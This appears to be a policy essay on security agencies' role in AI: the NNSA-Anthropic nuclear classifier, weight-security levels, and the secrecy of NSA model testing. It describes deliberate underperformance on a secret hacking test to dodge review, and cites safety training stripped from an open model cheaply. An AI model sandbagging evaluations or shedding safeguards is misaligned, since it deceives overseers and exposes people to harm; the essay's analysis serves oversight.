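Countries without leading AI companies have a harder choice. After the American government shut off Anthropic's Fable 5 in June, Anton Leicht (2026) wrote in *The Moonshot* that allies had lost access to the best model as "mere collateral damage" of domestic policy. He concluded that a country must compete at the frontier if it wants real independence, but that middle powers are not set up to do so. He still thinks negotiated access is their best hope. GCHQ was once years ahead of the universities with only a few mathematicians and some paper, but state-built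 AI is further out of reach for it than for the NSA.

### Testing models with secret knowledge

An agency can know something important about a model without knowing how to build one. The clearest example is the filter for nuclear questions that Anthropic built with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). This was difficult because the NNSA could not show Anthropic its secrets, and Anthropic did not want to show the NNSA its users' conversations.

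According to Anthropic, the work began in April 2024, and NNSA staff spent a year trying to draw dangerous information out of Claude in a secure environment. The agency then wrote a list of signs that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about power stations, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a level of secrecy that let Anthropic's staff see it. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, a program that labels conversations. To test it, the company wrote artificial conversations modelled on the NNSA's examples, and the agency checked whether the labels were right. The two sides then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

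FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the classifier was tested on more than 300 prompts. It caught 94.8 percent of the dangerous prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, and 96.2 percent of its labels were correct overall. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were dangerous, which leaves perhaps 80 harmless ones. With a sample that small, the classifier could still wrongly flag about 3 or 4 percent of harmless prompts in general.

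That matters because dangerous conversations are rare in real use. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 nuclear conversations are dangerous, and the classifier wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. It would catch about 95 dangerous conversations and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Anthropic did find false alarms in practice. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged people who were only discussing the news. A second program, which reviews several flagged conversations together, classified them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running.

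The NNSA knew more about nuclear weapons than Anthropic did, and that gave it standing with the company. It did not gain a lead in AI, since Anthropic wrote the classifier, ran it and discovered how it behaved with real users. The agency may also gain a tool, as Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that the two had been looking for ways to use Claude in top secret settings.

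Other agencies would like to repeat this. In October 2024 President Biden told the Energy Department and others to test AI models in classified settings, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). But few subjects are secret by law as nuclear weapons are. Hacking skill is spread among companies, criminals and universities. The NSA's stock of undisclosed software flaws would help it test models, but a company can also learn a good deal about its model's hacking ability by testing it on ordinary software.

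### Guarding the companies' models

A frontier model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Anyone who copies the file has most of what the company spent its money on. In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, set out five levels of security for these files, based on the kind of attacker each should stop.

| Level | Attacker the defences should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy target |
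| 3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable of those agencies |

In early December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3. According to Daily Sabah, the report relied on two unnamed people and Reuters could not confirm it. If the report is right, the two companies can more or less keep out a criminal gang, but a determined foreign intelligence service would probably get in.

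The threat comes from insiders as well as hackers. In October 2026 the FBI charged an OpenAI employee with hiding a recording device in a conference room where executives discussed research and dealings with the government. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* reported that Jay Clayton, who chairs the Super Intelligence Force, used the case to warn about spying by companies and states. He did not claim that a state was behind the alleged recording plot.

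President Trump had already directed the agencies, in a June memorandum, to guard frontier models and data centres from foreign adversaries, according to *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). DiMolfetta also reported that the FBI and the office that coordinates American intelligence were to build "deep, proactive" relationships with the companies.

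The NSA could help AI developers protect their models, since it knows how foreign intelligence services break in and does the same to them. But its own record of keeping secrets is mixed, as the Snowden and Shadow Brokers leaks showed. Better security would also not stop every kind of loss. The House Homeland Security Committee concluded that much of China's apparent progress came from capabilities extracted from American models. A rival can do this by asking a model many questions and training another model on the answers, without stealing the original model file.

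Guarding the models would give an agency standing on security and probably some knowledge of how the companies work. At first it would not give the agency a lead in AI, but strict security rules for researchers might do so over time. Aschenbrenner expected extreme vetting of researchers, constant monitoring, work in sealed rooms and less freedom to leave. Similar rules kept NSA mathematicians from taking their knowledge elsewhere. If the government imposed such rules on the best AI researchers, it would recreate one of the conditions behind its lead in cryptography, even if the researchers still worked for companies.

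### Why the NSA's word counted for DES

The NSA had no authority over DES, but the NBS, which did, deferred to it because nobody else in the government could judge a cipher.

The NSA has gained authority in AI before gaining the standing it had in cryptography. Under the June executive order, its director decides whether a model crosses the government's classified threshold. That decision would matter even if his staff knew no more about the model than the civilian testers at CAISI. The government can also get opinions from Britain's AI Security Institute, universities and rival companies. The NSA and the NNSA have secrets about hacking and weapons that these others lack. But there is no public reason to think that the NSA knows more than they do about whether a model might deceive its users or escape its developers' control.

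The outcome therefore depends a good deal on the civilian agencies. If CAISI, which is already small and has no permanent director, weakens further, the Commerce Department will be in the same position as the NBS in 1973. The NSA would then gain standing in AI without having learned anything new about it.

### Scale against law

The strongest argument that a state can't take the lead from the companies is that catching up once wouldn't be enough. A frontier model falls behind within months, so an agency would have to keep spending to stay level. In cryptography, by contrast, IBM found an attack on ciphers in 1974 that was still secret and useful in the late 1980s. An agency would also lack what the companies learn from running many experiments and from watching how millions of people use their products.

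Governments start slowly, too. Aschenbrenner, who favours a state project, recalled that after Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi got only $6,000 for his research. American officials also spent months ignoring a British report that a bomb was feasible. A delay of a year or more would set back an AI project much more than it did the atomic one, because the companies would have released several new models in the meantime.

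The opposing argument is that the state doesn't have to outbuild the companies, because it has power over them. In June, a Commerce Department decision took Anthropic's best models off the market overnight. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had threatened the company with the Defense Production Act, which lets the president make businesses accept government contracts for critical goods. *Fortune* speculated that using the act would have amounted to "soft nationalization". The Pentagon called Anthropic a supply-chain threat, a label that could have forced Amazon, Google and Nvidia to stop doing business with the company, according to Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026). The government also built the atomic bomb in under four years once it took the idea seriously at the end of 1941, by gathering scientists who had mostly never worked for it before.

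These powers are better suited to stopping AI work than to advancing it. An order can shut down a model, but it can't make researchers have good ideas, and they are free to resign. Some NSA analysts also lost access to Mythos 5 because of the June order, Defense One reported. A court blocked part of the Pentagon's action against Anthropic. The government also has less power as a buyer than it did in the 1950s, when the NSA was the only buyer for some of its computers. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the dispute, complained that the military had found itself "dependent on this one provider", a sign of weak bargaining power. Companies still want government contracts, but they can refuse some of the terms. When a developer asked whether OpenAI's contracts would oblige it to give the Pentagon an AGI, its head of national security partnerships replied, "We control which models we deploy."

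A security agency is unlikely to know more than the companies about building AI in the next few years. It could well lead them in uses such as reading intercepts or breaking into foreign networks, by combining their models with its own secrets. The larger change would come if Washington made the companies reserve their strongest models for the government. The agencies and companies would then share a lead over universities, the public and foreign states, much as the NSA and IBM shared knowledge of differential cryptanalysis, except that the agencies would be learning from the companies.

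## What would a larger role for security agencies cost AI research in openness?

In May 2026 the US government was still publishing some of its tests of AI models. On 1 May, CAISI, the Commerce Department's civilian testing centre, released a report on the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. In early June, days after President Trump signed the order that gave the NSA its role in testing, officials told CAISI to stop publishing. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a *Wall Street Journal* report republished by Hindustan Times, named Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of those officials. The halt was to last while the government put the order into effect, and CAISI kept testing models for other agencies.

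The report described a struggle over who should evaluate models, and did not mention any finding too dangerous to publish. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing. OpenAI argued for preserving CAISI's power, while David Sacks, a White House adviser, worried that overzealous testing would slow releases, whoever ran it.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected in a letter on 26 June (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). He praised the NSA's expertise and supported the effort to protect critical systems, but asked officials to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", because its findings helped other researchers and had warned American businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models.

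The halt was still in place in August, when Ro Khanna, a Democrat on the House committee that deals with China, asked the Commerce Department to justify it. His letter (Khanna 2026) also quoted a preliminary finding by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute that the safeguards on Kimi K3, a Chinese model, did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking. Some results were evidently still getting out, perhaps through the British side. In October CAISI and the NSA jointly published advice on AI agents, so the halt seems to apply more to test results than to general guidance.

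By November the centre had still not resumed its reports, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Two unnamed former officials said the government had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared the White House might alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the centre more attention and money.

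### Sixty pages, none released

The White House has also kept the rules for testing private. The June order classifies the hacking test and its threshold, but not the framework for reviewing models. When the White House finished that framework in August, an official told Axios that the government did not have to broadcast a document to everyone just because it was unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

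Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. Allen (2026), writing for the group in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, complained that nobody outside knew which companies took part in the framework or what law it rested on. The government agreed in September to produce documents but then declined to release the main ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

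Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the reply of 30 October, in which officials withheld in full all 30 records they had found, a total of 60 pages. One was a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The exemptions officials claimed for it included the one for classified information, which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. They also claimed the exemption for internal deliberations, although officials had shown companies a framework within days of 31 July.

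The secrecy has drawn complaints from both left and right. Twenty-eight groups, including the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the liberal Center for American Progress, signed Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) in September. They accepted that the government might need to withhold some parts, but argued that showing the rules only to the largest companies would put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage and might let the large companies shape the rules for everyone.

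### Three objections to a classified test

Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, pointed out that developers can refuse to hand over a model but cannot refuse the label. In Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, he objected that the NSA decides whether to apply the label "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". The agency shares its assessments with developers only "as appropriate". The label has no direct legal effect, but the government could use it to justify action under other laws, such as the export controls it applied to Anthropic in June.

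However, there is a good reason to hide the test from developers. A developer that hopes to avoid a review wants a low score, unlike on most AI benchmarks. Suppose the test has 100 hacking tasks and a model is covered if it completes at least 60. A developer that had seen the tasks could take a model able to complete 70 and train it to fail 15 of those. The model would score 55 and would not be covered, but it would be just as dangerous to other people's computers.

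The NSA could keep the test's tasks secret while explaining how the test works and telling developers their scores, just as a cipher's method can be public as long as its key is secret. A developer who disputed a score could ask for a second test with new tasks. If the threshold were also public, some developers might aim just below it, but they would find that difficult without the tasks to practise on.

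Merve Hickok, who leads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, was more concerned about the public. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) notes that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives congressional auditors no role. When the government assesses drugs or cars, it publishes its criteria and keeps records that courts and journalists can eventually examine. Hickok also doubted that foreign governments would trust the NSA to certify AI systems. The national delegates who rejected the agency's Simon and Speck ciphers in 2018 distrusted it even though they could inspect the designs.

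Hickok conceded that a classified test stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. The White House similarly argued that national security tests could contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. Hackers might also learn from a full report which model is best at a particular kind of break-in, or which trick gets past its safeguards.

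A report on a security weakness can be useful without explaining how to exploit it. CAISI's 2025 comparison of DeepSeek with American models gave the share of malicious requests each model obeyed, which showed that DeepSeek's models were much easier to misuse without showing how to misuse them. In 1994, NIST similarly announced a flaw in the SHA hash function without describing it. Outsiders could not verify that announcement at the time, and for the same reason a published score is a weaker form of openness than a published test. But a score still commits the government to a claim that someone may later prove wrong.

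The Federation of American Scientists worried about mistakes. Because the NSA both helps to write the test and applies it, no expert outside the government can notice an error. The case for secrecy is that each additional reviewer might leak, and that a review lasting at most 30 days leaves little time for second opinions.

Errors are likely because testing AI is an immature science. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that older methods check only the final result, such as whether an agent booked the right flight. An agent might book the right flight but make a serious mistake along the way, which a tester would see only by examining every step. Researchers usually find flaws like this by criticising each other's published tests, so a classified test with the same flaw could stay in use for years.

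The NSA's record shows why outsiders dislike having to rely on trust. The agency turned out to deserve trust on the S-boxes of DES but not on Dual EC DRBG, and outsiders could not have distinguished the two cases using its assurances alone.

### Does the NSA have a reason to keep dangers quiet?

A model that is good at hacking could help the NSA break into foreign networks, which gives the agency a motive to keep quiet about some of what it learns from testing.

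The NSA has little motive to hide the general fact that a model is dangerous, because it could not keep that secret for long. The developer knows, Britain's AI Security Institute often knows too, and the companies describe their models' hacking abilities in their own safety reports.

The NSA has a much stronger motive to hide the particular flaws that a model finds. If Mythos discovered a way into a router that both American hospitals and a foreign army used, the NSA would have to choose, as it did with EternalBlue, between reporting the flaw so that it could be fixed and keeping it secret so that the agency could exploit it.

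Some evidence points the other way. Press accounts blame Cairncross and his allies, not the NSA, for the halt to CAISI's reports. In December the NSA warned the public about the new attacks on encryption instead of keeping quiet and using them, though the companies also knew about the attacks, so the secret might not have lasted. The June order also set up a clearinghouse for sharing information about software flaws, which should help defenders if the agencies contribute what they know. But when Protect Democracy asked for the terms on which companies join GOLD EAGLE, apparently the same clearinghouse, the government released nothing.

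There is no public evidence that the NSA has suppressed a finding about an AI model. This is only slightly reassuring, because the findings are classified and outsiders would probably see no trace of a suppressed one.

### When publishing helps defenders

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, then at the University of Oxford, offered a way to think about such choices in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). They argued that publishing research helps attackers and defenders at the same time, and that the balance differs from field to field. It depends on questions like these:

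- Would attackers have found the knowledge anyway?
- Are they able to use it?
- How many more people will work on a defence once the problem is public?
- Is there an effective defence?
- How hard is it to get that defence to everyone who needs it?

Publishing software flaws usually does more good than harm. Somebody else may already have found the flaw, the manufacturer can often fix it by changing a few lines of code, and an automatic update can deliver the fix to millions of machines. Delivery can still fail, as it did when WannaCry struck computers whose owners had not installed Microsoft's fix.

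Shevlane and Dafoe thought that people working on AI had adopted the habits of computer security without checking whether they suited AI. Some harmful uses of AI exploit people and institutions, which are much harder to fix than software. If researchers publish a method for copying a voice from a short recording, nobody can send out an update that makes people recognise a fake phone call. Banks can stop using voices as passwords, but each bank has to make the change itself, and criminals can use the method until it does.

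An openly released model is a good test of the argument because the developer publishes the finished tool, not just the idea. Attackers gain a lot if nothing as good is already available. A company can ban a user who asks its model to write malicious software, but it cannot take back a file that people have downloaded. The safeguards inside the file offer little protection. Gade and colleagues showed in *BadLlama* (2023) that they could remove the safety training from one of Meta's open models for less than $200 while preserving its general abilities.

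How well defenders can respond to an open release depends on what the model can do. If the danger is hacking, defenders can run the same model on their own software to find and fix the flaws, but this takes time. Breaking Defense reported that Anthropic held back its Mythos model and gave a preview to 150 organisations so that they could start repairs. An open release gives attackers and defenders the model on the same day, and attackers need only one unfixed flaw. If the danger is faked voices or help with making a pathogen, there may be nothing comparable to fix, and an open release looks worse.

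So Shevlane and Dafoe's warning applies to some AI abilities more than others. An AI that finds software flaws resembles the software case because the flaws it finds can be patched. The difference between software and AI matters most when the targets are people rather than software.

Their questions also apply to test results. Hackers learn little from a report that an open model will help them, since they can download the model and try it, but a hospital or small software company can learn a good deal because it is unlikely to run such a test itself. The case for publishing is therefore strongest for open models. CAISI's public reports on DeepSeek covered such models, but the White House's new framework leaves them out.

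Publishing flaws in closed models calls for more caution. If testers find a trick that gets past a closed model's safeguards, the company can block it for every user at once, so it makes sense to tell the company first and publish after the fix.

### Ways to lower the cost

Four arrangements could give security agencies a role in testing with less secrecy. The table shows how far each would answer the objections above.

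| Arrangement | Can a developer contest a result? | Can the public check it? | Can outsiders catch mistakes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian body in charge, agency advising | Yes, except on secret parts | If the body is free to publish | Partly |
| Publication after a delay | Not in time for that model | Yes, later | Yes, later |
| Cleared outside reviewers | Through the reviewers | No | Yes, but only a few people |
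| Open competition | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Britain comes closest to putting a civilian body in charge. Its AI Security Institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that a former chief AI officer of GCHQ became the institute's interim director in 2025. It also noted that recent safety reports from OpenAI and Anthropic listed several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by CAISI.

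Under this arrangement, civilians go without some secret knowledge because the security agency decides what to share. It also needs civilians who are free to speak and who know enough to reject bad advice, which NIST failed to do over Dual EC DRBG. CAISI was a civilian body in June, yet an instruction from a few officials silenced it. A law requiring it to publish would protect it better than its place in the Commerce Department did.

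The government could delay publishing a result for a fixed period while companies repaired whatever it exposed. OpenAI did something similar in 2019 with its text generator GPT-2, publishing a small version in February and the largest in November. It reported no strong evidence of misuse in between. But two graduates of Brown University released a copy about the size of the largest version in August, so the delay kept a model of that size from the public for about six months.

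Delaying publication does more harm in AI than in cryptography. A report on a cipher is still useful after a year, but a report on an AI model may not be, because the company may have replaced the model by then. Any delay has to be short and set in advance, because agencies that decide case by case can always find a reason to wait, as the long secrecy over differential cryptanalysis suggests.

The Federation of American Scientists proposed that government-funded research centres with cleared staff, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and the Institute for Defense Analyses, check the tests. These centres already have secure buildings, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI companies. The federation also proposed that NIST publish the criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who get models early. It admitted that an extra reviewer would take time and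 resources.

These centres are less independent of the NSA. The part of the Institute for Defense Analyses that the federation named has worked for the agency on codebreaking since the Cold War. The public would also have to take the reviewers' word. The five experts who vouched for the Skipjack cipher did little to build public trust in the Clipper chip, although nobody has broken the full cipher since.

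The open contest that produced the Advanced Encryption Standard let anybody attack every entry, which is why users trust the winner. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a comparable AI competition between 2023 and 2025, in which teams built systems to find and fix software flaws automatically. The finalists released their systems for others to use.

Competitions work well for defensive tools but poorly for hacking tests. Publishing a good cipher doesn't weaken it, but a published test loses its value as soon as developers train on it. A competition could still settle the method of testing, with the NSA writing the secret tasks. It would also be slow, since the encryption contest took almost four years and a model can be out of date within a year.

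Some improvements wouldn't require a new institution. In August a group of senators asked the administration how it decides to limit access to advanced models. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026) requested an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary. The NSA could report its tests in the same form, with the scores in the open part and the tasks in the annex. The president might have to amend the June order first, because it classifies the testing process and the threshold, but he could publish the seven-page framework without amending it.
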